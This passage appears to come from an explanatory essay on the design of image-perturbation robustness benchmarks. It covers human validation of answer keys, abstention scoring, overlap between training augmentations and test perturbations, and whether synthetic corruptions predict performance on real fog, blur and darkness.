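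A test that kept the original name as the correct answer throughout would score these models as more robust than people. But the models may agree too often. When Tür and colleagues showed one of them, Qwen2-VL, pairs of entirely different objects, it gave 30% of the pairs a rating of 6. The human ratings cover large edits such as missing parts and new textures, not blur or noise. The participants also saw the original, so their ratings don't measure whether someone could recognise the altered object without it.

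### A procedure for checking the answers

Automatic checks aren't enough to guarantee valid images. Tür and colleagues filtered their images with a two-stage automatic procedure, then looked at 100 of the larger edits themselves and found that 18 were noisy or otherwise undesirable. A designer of a graded perturbation test can check its images as follows:

1. Draw 60 images at random from the hard level of each type. If none of the 60 is invalid, the true share is unlikely to be above 5%. For types that change colour or geometry, check the other levels too.
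2. Show each image to three people who haven't seen the original, with no time limit. Give them the question, the answer options and two extra choices: "can't tell" and "more than one answer fits". Mix in some clean images to measure ordinary human error and find mistakes in the key.
3. Sort the results. If people agree on a new answer, the correct answer has probably changed. If they choose "can't tell", the evidence is probably gone. If they split between answers, the image is probably ambiguous.
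4. Correct the key where a rule covers every case, such as exchanging left and right after a horizontal flip. If many images of one type are invalid, lower its strength or check all of them, and drop the invalid ones.
5. Report the human score at each level beside the model's, on the same images.

With 42 types, the hard level alone needs 7,560 answers, or about 32 hours of work at 15 seconds each.

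A designer who drops an image from the hard set must also drop it from the clean, easy and medium sets. Otherwise the hard set contains only the images that best withstand the perturbation, while the clean set contains all of them, and the accuracy drop is calculated from two different sets of questions.

Invented scores show what the human results add:

| Set | People (%) | Model (%) |
|---|---|---|
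| Clean | 96 | 88 |
| Medium | 93 | 76 |
| Hard | 70 | 58 |

The model loses 30 points from clean to hard images, but people lose 26, so much of the model's drop may come from unreadable images. At the medium level, the model loses 12 points and people lose 3, which is better evidence of a weakness in the model. These averages can still be misleading, because people and the model may fail on different images. It is therefore most useful to count the perturbed images that people answer correctly but the model gets wrong, despite answering the clean versions correctly.

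Checking with people doesn't work for every task. Most people can't answer MMMU-Pro's university-level questions even on clean images, so the designer would need experts, or could ask people to copy out the labels and numbers that a question depends on. In AI-image detection, people may not see the traces that image generators leave, and a strong detector trained on processed images is a better check. Even in object recognition, the evidence may still be there when people fail, since the trained networks of 2018 sometimes beat people.

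### When the right response is not to answer

Unreadable images are worth keeping in a test because a system will encounter them in use, as a car's camera does in thick fog. But this doesn't justify scoring them with the original answer key. If nobody can read a road sign, a system that reports the sign as unreadable is more useful than one that guesses the speed limit, even if the guess is right.

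Most of these tests don't let a model answer that an image is unreadable. In its standard mode, VLM-RobustBench prompts the model for only the letter of the correct option, and Saxena and colleagues count a reply as correct only if the letter matches the key. A model that recognises an image as unreadable therefore has to guess, and a wrong guess gets the same score as a confident wrong answer.

A tester can add a "can't tell" option and give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*c* for a wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points from answering, so it should answer only if

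*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3, when it is more than 75% sure. The penalty should reflect how much harm a mistake would do in use, so it should be higher for a system that reads medicine labels than for one that sorts holiday photographs.

Readable and unreadable images also need separate scores, because abstaining is correct only on the unreadable ones. A model that always replies "can't tell" would score perfectly on the unreadable images and zero on the readable ones, but a single average could make it look mediocre on both.

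## Training on the perturbations used in the test

A model's score can mislead if it was trained on similarly perturbed images, even when the test images are readable and the answer key is right. The programs that blur, darken and compress images for a test are also standard training tools. In data augmentation, developers apply them at random to training images and keep the labels, so that the model learns to give the same answer for a damaged copy as for the original.

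Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on ImageNet-C's perturbation types because doing so can inflate scores. Any such rule is limited, because a perturbation it doesn't list can have almost the same effect as one it does.

### Transfer between types

Laugros and colleagues trained three copies of their ResNet-18 animal classifier, each with a different kind of noise added to some of the training images, and tested every copy on all three kinds. The scores are accuracy on noisy images divided by accuracy on clean ones, so 1 means no loss:

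| Noise in training | Gaussian | Salt-and-pepper | Speckle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Gaussian | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Speckle | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The copy trained on speckle noise had no Gaussian noise in its training, yet it kept 97% of its accuracy under Gaussian noise, almost as much as the copy trained on Gaussian noise. If a test included Gaussian noise but not speckle noise, a rule against training on the test's perturbation types would still allow training on speckle noise, which would give nearly the same benefit as training on Gaussian noise.

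Training on one blur also helps with other blurs. Under defocus blur, the ordinary classifier kept 61% of its accuracy, a copy trained on motion blur kept 90%, and a copy trained on glass blur kept 96%. Laugros and colleagues saw this transfer only from one noise to another or from one blur to another. Training on blur didn't help with Gaussian noise.

However, names aren't a reliable guide to these families. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained classifiers on images made by blending several altered copies of a picture. For some classifiers, the copies had only geometric changes, such as shifts and rotations, and for others only colour changes. None trained on blur, but those trained on geometric changes did much better on motion blur than a classifier trained on clean images, while those trained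 on colour changes did no better. This is probably because several shifted copies of a picture look like a smear when blended.

To measure this similarity, Mintun and colleagues used the internal features of a network trained with only ordinary augmentation. If *g*(*x*) stands for the features of image *x*, the effect of a transformation *t* is the average change it causes:

*f*(*t*) = E<sub>*x*</sub> [ *g*(*t*(*x*)) − *g*(*x*) ]

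They averaged this effect over 100 random versions of a test perturbation to get *f*<sub>test</sub>, drew 100,000 random transformations *a* from the training program, and took the distance to the closest one:

minimal sample distance = min<sub>*a*</sub> ‖ *f*(*a*) − *f*<sub>test</sub> ‖

They used the closest transformation instead of the average because a network can learn from rare examples. When they trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until impulse noise made up almost none of the mixture.

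Mintun and colleagues then trained classifiers with all 512 possible subsets of nine basic transformations. For 12 of the 15 perturbation types in CIFAR-10-C, classifiers trained on transformations closer to the test perturbation tended to make fewer errors (the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6). Distance predicted error poorly for brightness.

### A test set unlike ImageNet-C

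If part of a method's success on ImageNet-C comes from similarity, its advantage should shrink on perturbations that look different. Mintun and colleagues built a set to check this:

1. They wrote 30 new perturbations, including warps, colour distortions and patterns that cover part of the picture.
2. They assembled many candidate sets, keeping the average error of an ordinarily trained network close to its error on ImageNet-C.
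3. They measured how far each perturbation's average effect lay from the effects of ImageNet-C's types, and kept the ten that were furthest away. Among these are bright sparkles, a checkerboard of blanked squares and the rippling distortion of light through water.
4. They chose five severities for each, again matching the ordinary network's average error on ImageNet-C.

They fixed this procedure before looking at the results for any special training method, so they did not pick perturbations on which those methods failed. These are the error rates of ResNet-50 networks, in per cent, and each method's gain over ordinary training:

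| Training method | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, new set | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (repainted photographs) | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT (noise that a second network learns to make harmful) | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
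| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

The methods kept between an eighth and two thirds of their gains. Patch Gaussian and AugMix are nearly tied on ImageNet-C but 4.2 points apart on the new set. For the last three rows, Mintun and colleagues used published networks with other training settings, so part of those gains may not come from augmentation.

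Even Patch Gaussian's gain of 1.1 points is probably an overestimate. About three quarters of it comes from one perturbation, a scatter of dark specks that Mintun and colleagues consider conceptually similar to ImageNet-C's impulse noise. Their distance measure had wrongly placed the two far apart. The gain averages 0.3 points on the other nine perturbations.

The new set could simply be harder for any robust network, so they also ran five networks that don't rely mainly on augmentation. These networks' errors changed by −3.4 to +1.1 points from ImageNet-C to the new set. AutoAugment's increase of 0.7 points is within that range, so it isn't evidence of familiarity. The other methods' errors increased by 3.2 to 7.3 points, well outside the range.

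### Training with and without the overlap

Developers who control the training can measure the effect of overlap directly by training the model twice. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (Efe and Temizel, October 2026) does this with a factory inspection classifier that looks for missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. In the test, a program randomly leaves each photograph unchanged, darkens it by 20%, 40% or 60%, or shrinks the picture within its frame by 5%, 10% or 15%.

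The full version of the classifier trained on brightness changes and shrinking that covered all of these strengths. For the other version, Efe and Temizel removed the shrinking and the whole group of related tonal changes, including contrast and sharpening as well as brightness. The scores are ROC AUC, in per cent:

| Training | Clean | Perturbed | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With brightness changes and shrinking | 94.9 | 94.1 | 0.8 |
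| Without them | 93.2 | 92.5 | 0.7 |

The overlapping augmentations raised the scores on clean and perturbed images by about the same amount, so here they improved general accuracy but explain almost none of the robustness. Two existing detectors, CSAD and SALAD, scored higher on clean images but lost 29.6 and 34.1 points under the same perturbations.

Efe and Temizel list only one random seed, so the difference of 0.1 points between the drops is too small to interpret. Both versions kept blur and noise in training, which may contribute to their robustness. One of the blurs blends slightly enlarged copies of the image, which is loosely related to shrinking it. Both versions also started from a network pretrained with the DINOv3 method. Methods of this kind usually train on randomly cropped and recoloured copies of each image, so the second version may already have had some exposure to changes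 of size and brightness.

### The NTIRE 2026 competition

The NTIRE competition for detectors of AI-generated images had some protection against this kind of preparation, because its organisers changed the distortion types between stages and made the later stages harder. But they also gave the teams a program with 12 types for distorting training images, and the teams could look at the validation and public test images. The table gives the average scores of five teams over the public and private tests:

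| Rank | Team | Clean AUC | Robust AUC | Distortions in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MICV | 0.9974 | 0.9723 | single distortions and multi-step chains |
| 2 | Ant International | 0.9972 | 0.9721 | four levels, from clean images to six stacked distortions |
| 3 | TeleAI-TeleGuard | 0.9786 | 0.9251 | the official types at greater strength, and added types |
| 5 | vincentlc | 0.9527 | 0.8730 | the official program on every image, up to three distortions |
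| 9 | Shallow Real | 0.9953 | 0.8336 | the official program |

Ant International's heaviest training level applies more distortions than the test, which never uses more than five. TeleAI-TeleGuard added speckle noise, colour casts and moiré patterns after inspecting the validation images. The team's paper, *Boosting Robust AIGI Detection with Lora-based Pairwise Training* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), describes analysing the public test images too.

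This fitting seems to have helped very little. Xia and colleagues report that, in an experiment with a smaller model, the extra distortion types and greater strength raised the AUC for clean and distorted images together on the public test from 89.27% to 89.58%. The comparison model had apparently already trained on the standard distortions. With additional training data, the same kind of model reached 92.67%, and a larger one reached 95.15%.

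Training on images distorted by the official program doesn't explain the ranking either. Vincentlc distorted every training image with the program and still finished about ten points behind the two leading teams, which used much larger training sets and combined several large networks. But every team had the program, so training with it may have raised all the robust scores.

The private test was meant to show how the detectors handle unseen data. It contained new images and some new generators, but most of its distortions had been used before. According to the lists that Gushchin and colleagues publish, 17 of its 24 distortion types had appeared in a validation set and 22 in the public test. Only glass blur and a combination of JPEG with JPEG 2000 compression were new, and JPEG 2000 had already appeared on its own.

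Glass blur may have been somewhat familiar, since the official program included other blurs and noise. In experiments by Laugros and colleagues, a classifier trained on defocus blur kept 98% of its accuracy under glass blur, compared with 74% for the ordinary classifier. Mintun and colleagues found that, across the training methods they compared, glass blur behaved more like noise than like other blurs, probably because it scrambles pixels.

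Seven of the nine leading teams had a higher robust score on the private test than on the public one, which is good evidence that they hadn't merely fitted their detectors to the public images. But it is weak evidence about how the detectors would handle new kinds of distortion, because the robust scores mainly measure how well a detector works on chains of distortions its developers could prepare for. A further private set, built from a family of distortions absent from all earlier stages, would measure performance on new kinds.

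### Choosing distortions by a detector's failures

When organisers use their own detectors to choose the hardest distortion types, as they did for NTIRE, the choice makes the test more demanding but can also bias it against similar detectors. Suppose two detectors have these invented AUCs:

| Distortion | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Noise | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Compression | 0.80 | 0.80 |
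| Cropping | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mean of all four | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mean of A's two hardest | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The two detectors are equally good overall on the four types. If the organisers keep only the two types that are hardest for A, then A and any detector with similar weaknesses will look much worse than B, because the test will no longer include the noise that B handles badly.

Gushchin and colleagues don't name the detectors they used for the selection, so we can't tell which teams, if any, were at a disadvantage. Organisers can reduce the bias by choosing perturbation types that are hard on average for several very different detectors and publishing the detectors' names and scores. They should also leave those detectors out of the ranking.

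### When the training data are undisclosed

Checking for overlap requires knowing what a model was trained on. The minimal sample distance, for example, is computed using samples from the training program. Many developers of vision-language models publish neither their training images nor a full list of augmentations, and some do not release weights.

Images from the web already contain compression, watermarks, overlaid captions and blur, so even a complete list of augmentations wouldn't show every perturbation a model was trained on. In the experiment with impulse noise and motion blur, a very small share of noisy images was enough to keep the error low. The Qwen3-VL models lose only about 0.3 points to strong JPEG compression in VLM-RobustBench, but we can't tell from the score whether they were trained on millions of compressed photographs or whether the compression leaves enough detail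 to answer the questions.

A tester can still look for indirect evidence, for example by writing new perturbations after the model's release, matching them in difficulty to familiar ones on a network whose training is known, and running the model on both. A much larger drop on the new perturbations would suggest that the model was trained on the familiar ones. But the results of the five comparison networks in Mintun and colleagues' experiment changed by up to 3.4 points without any such explanation, so a gap of two or three points wouldn't be convincing.

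### Ways to limit the overlap

Mintun and colleagues recommend treating perturbations like any other data in machine learning, with one set for developing a method and a dissimilar set for the final test. ImageNet-C has four extra perturbation types for tuning, but they are too similar to the main 15 for this purpose. One of the four is speckle noise, and the table at the start of this section shows how well training on it carries over to Gaussian noise, which is one of the main 15.

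A designer therefore has to hold out whole families of perturbations, and needs a way to identify them. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* introduces a score for overlap, in which training on one perturbation protects a model against another. The score ranges from 0 to 1, according to *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*. Scoring every pair among 42 types would take 43 training runs, one for each type and one without perturbations. That is practical with a small network, but the families found this way may differ for a large vision-language model. Held-out types also stop being held out once developers can download and train on them.

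Keeping the perturbation recipe secret protects the test for longer, but outsiders then can't check whether the images are readable or the answers still correct, and someone has to run every model on the organisers' behalf. If the organisers test a closed model through its developer's online service, they also give that developer the images. They can replace the recipe each year, but they need to rerun some older models on the new version to tell whether a higher score came from better models or an easier test.

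The easiest measure is for developers to list the augmentations they used in training and how strong they were. This relies on their honesty, and readers have to check the list for augmentations that have similar effects to the test perturbations, as well as those with the same names. The list is most useful alongside a second version of the model trained without the overlapping augmentations. A training run took Efe and Temizel about 40 minutes on one graphics card, but few developers of large vision-language models would repeat their training for a robustness test.

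### Training for known conditions

A factory that knows its lamps will dim has good reason to train its inspection system on darkened photographs, since this prepares the system for the conditions it will meet. Using the same perturbations in training and testing is desirable when the claim is about those conditions. The test photographs still have to be new to the model, and the claim should cover only the strengths tested. Efe and Temizel's full version scores 94.1% on a mixture of clean photographs, darkening of up to 60% and shrinking of up to 15%, which is the relevant figure for a factory that expects this mixture.

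A claim about unfamiliar conditions needs a test on changes left out of training. The version without the overlap scored 92.5% on changes left out of its final training, which suggests that the method can handle some unfamiliar changes. But a factory would probably install the full version, and Efe and Temizel didn't test that one on anything comparably new. Finding out how it handles glare or a shadow across the product would require adding those to the test and leaving them out of the training.

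In Laugros and colleagues' experiments, a classifier kept 96% of its accuracy under Gaussian noise after training on ten perturbations that included Gaussian noise. It kept 83% after training on only the other nine, and 81% with no augmentation. A developer whose cameras produce Gaussian noise can fairly quote the 96%. The 83%, only two points above the result without augmentation, is a better guide to how the classifier would handle a kind of image damage that nobody anticipated.

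## Whether scores predict performance on real images

Most people who run a perturbation test care about real fog and darkness, and use simulated versions as a substitute. They may want the scores to predict how much accuracy a model will lose on real degraded images, which of several models will do best on them, or which conditions will make a model fail.

How models rank, how much their scores fall and which conditions harm them most are separate predictions, and a test can get one right and the others wrong. Suppose synthetic fog lowers model A's score by 5 points and model B's by 10, while real fog lowers them by 25 and 40. The test ranks the models correctly but greatly underestimates both losses. It could also rank the models correctly in every condition and still make fog look less harmful than snow when real fog does more harm.

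### A direct comparison with real weather

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared synthetic and real bad weather using semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of a street photograph as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The score is mean intersection over union, which divides the area where the predicted and true regions for each class overlap by the total area they cover, then averages the results over the classes.

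All the models were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs taken in ordinary weather in 50 cities in and around Germany. The paper lists 26 combinations of architecture and backbone (the part of the network that extracts features) for this dataset, from UNet (2015) to the more recent Mask2Former and InternImage.

For the synthetic test, Agnihotri and colleagues applied ImageNet-C's 15 perturbations to the Cityscapes validation images. They used only severity 3, because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong for this kind of task. For the real test, they used ACDC, which has similar street scenes photographed at night and in fog, rain and snow. They then calculated the correlation between the models' scores on the two tests:

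| Synthetic images | Real images | Correlation | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 types | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.85 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

The intervals are not from the paper. They assume the 26 models are independent, but many share an architecture or a backbone, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Even without that extra uncertainty, the intervals for fog and night include zero, so these results are compatible with no relationship.

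The night result is unsurprising because ImageNet-C's brightness program makes pictures lighter, not darker. Synthetic snow has the highest correlation in the table, although Agnihotri and colleagues note that it looks different from real snow to a human observer. Frost, which lays a semi-transparent picture of ice over the photograph, correlated more strongly with real fog than synthetic fog did, although the two intervals overlap. A designer therefore can't judge from a perturbation's name or appearance whether it will rank models in the same order as the real condition does.

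The overall correlation of 0.759 supports using the synthetic average to rank segmentation models roughly. It does not measure how much performance the models lose, because it would be the same if every model scored 20 points lower on the real images.

Part of the correlation may also come from the models' performance on clean images. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated the scores themselves, not the drops, and a model that is better on clean images will tend to score higher on both tests. Suppose clean scores vary between models with a standard deviation of 6 points, and the drops on the two tests vary with a standard deviation of 4, independently of each other and of the clean scores. The correlation between the scores would still be

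6² / (6² + 4²) = 0.69

even though a model's synthetic drop said nothing about its real one. The models' clean scores are the same in every row of the table, so they can't by themselves explain why snow agrees so much better than fog. Repeating the calculation with drops instead of scores would show how much of the agreement concerns robustness.

Given their own results for fog and night, Agnihotri and colleagues go too far in concluding that researchers do not need to photograph bad weather. They also tested only severity 3, which they list as a limitation, so their study provides no evidence on whether an easy or a hard set would rank the models as well.

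### The dispute of 2020

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 image classifiers in 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes carried over poorly to natural ones.

They first separated robustness from general accuracy. If one classifier falls from 80% to 75% on a new set of images and another falls from 90% to 76%, the second is still slightly more accurate on the new set but has lost 14 points instead of 5. Taori and colleagues fitted a curve *β* to 78 ordinary classifiers, which gives the accuracy to expect on the new set from a classifier's accuracy on the standard one. A classifier's effective robustness is how far it beats this expectation:

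*ρ* = accuracy on the new set − *β*(accuracy on the standard set)

Among classifiers with special training or extra data, the correlation between robustness to image corruptions and effective robustness on unmodified images varied by test set. It was 0.24 for ImageNetV2, a second set of photographs collected to reproduce ImageNet's test set, and −0.01 for ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. It was higher for two sets of video frames, at 0.61 and 0.52.

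Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed an early version of this work. They collected 1,000 real blurry photographs by searching Flickr for the names of ImageNet classes together with the word "blurry", and compared ten networks' errors on them with their average errors on ImageNet-C's four blurs. Six of the networks show the pattern:

| Network | Synthetic blur error (%) | Real blur error (%) |
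|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 65 | 58.7 |
| with pretraining on about ten times the data | 59 | 54.8 |
| with AugMix | 54 | 54.4 |
| with DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 45 | 51.7 |
| ResNet-152 (a larger network) | 58 | 54.3 |

The published averages for all ten networks give a rank correlation of about 0.94, so the synthetic blurs ranked the networks in nearly the same order as the real blurs, but they overstated the improvements. DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered the synthetic error by 20 points but the real error by only 7. AugMix alone was 4 points better than the larger network on synthetic blur and no better on real blur, where the two differed by a single photograph. One possible reason is the similarity between training and test perturbations described in the previous section.

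These photographs have no sharp counterparts, so researchers can use them only to compare models' error rates on blurry pictures, not to measure how many points real blur takes off a model's score.

The two groups reached different conclusions largely because they used different kinds of real image. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs that were not selected for being damaged, so there is little reason to expect resistance to noise or blur to help with them. Video frames are more likely to contain blur and compression, which may be why Taori and colleagues found higher correlations on them. Training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images raised its accuracy on one of the video sets by 6.3 points, but did not consistently help on their other natural sets.

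Hendrycks and colleagues found the same limit in their own data. They trained classifiers to recognise types of business from photographs of shopfronts in North America and tested them on shopfronts in France, where the buildings look different. The error of an ordinary ResNet-50 rose from 27.2% to 56.7%. DeepAugment, which had helped with blur, did not help here, and the error in France was 59.1%.

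The choice of models mattered too. Most of the training methods that Taori and colleagues tested gave little or no benefit on natural images, while Hendrycks and colleagues introduced a new method, DeepAugment. In the final version of their paper, Taori and colleagues also tested DeepAugment combined with AugMix, and measured an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet's objects. By then the two groups agreed that some gains carry over to some real images, but they drew different lessons. Hendrycks and colleagues called their results a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks.

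### Evidence for vision-language models

Neither the 2020 papers nor the segmentation study tested models that answer questions about images. Saxena and colleagues describe research on the robustness of such models as less mature than research on vision-only models. Their test and the one by Sui and colleagues use only programmed changes, so neither shows how closely results on synthetic damage match results on real damage.

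The segmentation result may not carry over. Among the older classifiers, accuracy on the standard test predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, so any measure of general accuracy would have ranked them well. This may not hold for vision-language models. According to *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), their accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated on MMRobust-Bench, an earlier test with 14 corruptions and seven sets of questions. The same paper suggests that models which examine an image in tiles at several scales may handle blur better than models with a fixed input size. If so, a ranking made on small benchmark pictures could change on full-size camera photographs.

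Real and synthetic severity levels are also hard to match. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) notes that studies of real camera faults usually lack a shared scheme for relating their severities to those of synthetic benchmarks. Without one, a tester can't tell whether a foggy photograph corresponds to easy, medium or hard synthetic fog.

A tester could use R-Bench's pairs of good and degraded photographs to compare real degradation with synthetic levels. The tester would apply a matching synthetic degradation to the good photograph in each pair at three levels, then ask a model the same question about the original pair and the three synthetic versions. Because the scene and question stay the same, each model's drop in score on the real degraded photographs can be compared with its drop at each synthetic level. With enough pairs and models, this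 would test separately whether the synthetic drops predict how much performance models lose, how they rank and which conditions harm them.

### AegisBench at night

Vinaykumar and Kamasani checked one of their synthetic conditions, low light, against real photographs. At the darkest level in *AegisBench*, all three detectors found nobody in either dataset. They then took the 300 darkest images from part of VisDrone, a collection of drone photographs, and confirmed by eye that each showed dusk or night. The YOLOv11 detector they had trained on SARD found 2 of the 759 people in these images.

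The synthetic test had predicted failure in the dark, and the detector did fail. But when Vinaykumar and Kamasani used synthetic darkness to improve the detectors, the improvement did not carry over. They fine-tuned each one on SARD images, half of them darkened to one of the two milder levels, and kept the darkest level for testing:

| Detector | Recall at the darkest level, before | Recall at the darkest level, after | Average change under the other eight perturbations (points) |
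|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0% | 12.1% | +3.7 |
| RT-DETR | 0% | 5.9% | −4.3 |
| YOLOv11 | 0% | 18.8% | −1.9 |

On the real night images, the fine-tuned YOLOv11 found 4 people instead of 2. A recall of 18.8% would have meant about 143.

Both results can be true because a detector can fail on two sets of images for different reasons. Synthetic darkness could predict the failure just by being too hard for the detector, as the real night images were. Training on it could help only if the detector learned something that was also useful in those images. The detector learned to find people in SARD's rescue scenes, which a formula had darkened and made noisy, whereas the VisDrone images show city streets under artificial light, with pedestrians of different sizes. Real night photographs may also contain blur from long exposures and the effects of a camera's own noise reduction, which the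 formula does not simulate.

The detector might have failed on the same streets in daylight. Vinaykumar and Kamasani acknowledge that the change of scene caused part of the failure, and that a matched daytime set would separate this from the effect of darkness. If YOLOv11 found 70% of the people in daylight, darkness would be the likely cause of the failure at night. If it found only 3%, we could learn almost nothing about the effect of darkness from the night images, and training for darkness could hardly have helped.

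Researchers could also repeat the experiment with a YOLOv11 first trained on daytime VisDrone images. If synthetic darkness still didn't improve its performance at night, the program would be the more likely cause. The current check only weakly supports the prediction that this detector fails in the dark. It provides no evidence about ranking, since only one detector was tested on the real images.

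### How common each level is

Even if every synthetic score matched its real counterpart, a tester would need to know how often each condition occurs before combining the scores into a forecast. *VisMoDAl* (2025), a tool for analysing the robustness of vision-language models, builds this into its definition of corruption robustness, which weights each corruption by its approximate frequency in the real world. For one perturbation at three levels, the expected score is

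*w*<sub>easy</sub> × score<sub>easy</sub> + *w*<sub>medium</sub> × score<sub>medium</sub> + *w*<sub>hard</sub> × score<sub>hard</sub>

where the weights are the levels' shares of the images and add up to 1. A plain average gives each level a weight of one third. As a forecast, it describes a deployment in which easy, medium and hard images are equally common and clean images never occur.

The choice of weights can decide which model looks better. These are the recalls of two detectors under smoke on HERIDAL, from Vinaykumar and Kamasani's results, with averages for three invented deployments:

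| | RT-DETR | YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|
| Light smoke | 0.751 | 0.668 |
| Medium smoke | 0.629 | 0.528 |
| Heavy smoke | 0.320 | 0.407 |
| Equal weights | **0.567** | 0.534 |
| Mostly light (70%, 20%, 10%) | **0.684** | 0.614 |
| Mostly heavy (10%, 20%, 70%) | 0.425 | **0.457** |

RT-DETR is better when light, medium and heavy smoke are weighted equally, but YOLOv11 is better for a team that flies mainly in heavy smoke. If light and medium smoke are equally common, YOLOv11 becomes the better model when heavy smoke makes up more than about 51% of the images. A team that doesn't know its exact weights may still know whether its share of heavy smoke is above that level.

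Including clean images can reverse the order again, because RT-DETR's recall on them is 0.792 and YOLOv11's is 0.769. If 80% of a team's images are clean and the rest have mostly heavy smoke, RT-DETR's overall recall is 0.719 and YOLOv11's is 0.707. The dataset has only 337 people in 101 images, and the two detectors' confidence intervals under heavy smoke overlap, so a team would need more data before relying on any of these differences.

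Testers also have to decide which images to count. Search missions happen when something has gone wrong, so bad conditions are probably more common on them than on training flights. Weights estimated from all of a drone's footage could therefore be too low for smoke and darkness.

### Field data for the weights

To estimate the weights, a tester needs a random sample of images from actual use rather than a collection of memorable failures. The sample has to include frames in which the system reported nothing, because a detector in *AegisBench* usually draws no box at all when it misses someone. Only a human check will find any people missed in those frames. Once labelled, the sample would also provide scores on real images to compare with the synthetic ones.

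Each image then needs a level, which is easiest to assign when levels have physical units. A light meter on the drone can relate a flight to *AegisBench*'s low-light levels, which Vinaykumar and Kamasani give in photographic stops. For smoke, they give the optical depth *τ*, which measures how much light is lost between the ground and the camera, as 0.36, 0.80 and 1.39. A standard formula, which treats an object as visible while it keeps 2% of its contrast, converts this into visibility for a camera at distance *d*:

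visibility = 3.9 × *d* / *τ*

For an object 100 metres away, the three levels correspond to visibilities of about 1,080, 490 and 280 metres. The tester can compare these with readings from a visibility meter. For settings without physical units, people would have to match field images to synthetic examples by eye.

The frequencies of rare levels take the most data to estimate. If heavy smoke occurs on 2% of flights, estimating that share to within one percentage point takes about 750 independent flights. Extra frames from the same flight add little information because the smoke changes slowly.

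The records also have to show which perturbations occur together. Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested one perturbation at a time and note that a real flood at night combines several. Suppose 20% of images are dark and 20% are blurred, and a detector finds 90% of people in clean images, 60% in dark or blurred ones and 10% when an image is both. If darkness and blur occur independently, 4% of images have both, and the average recall is

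0.64 × 90% + 0.32 × 60% + 0.04 × 10% = 77.2%

If all the dark images are also blurred, perhaps because the camera uses longer exposures at night, the average is

0.80 × 90% + 0.20 × 10% = 74%

The average falls by only about three points, but the detector now nearly fails on 20% of images instead of 4%. Separate counts of dark and blurred images would be identical in the two cases, so the tester has to record both properties for each image.

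A test that applies several perturbations at once can't cover every combination, but a sample of images from the field would show which combinations are common enough to include and how often each should appear.
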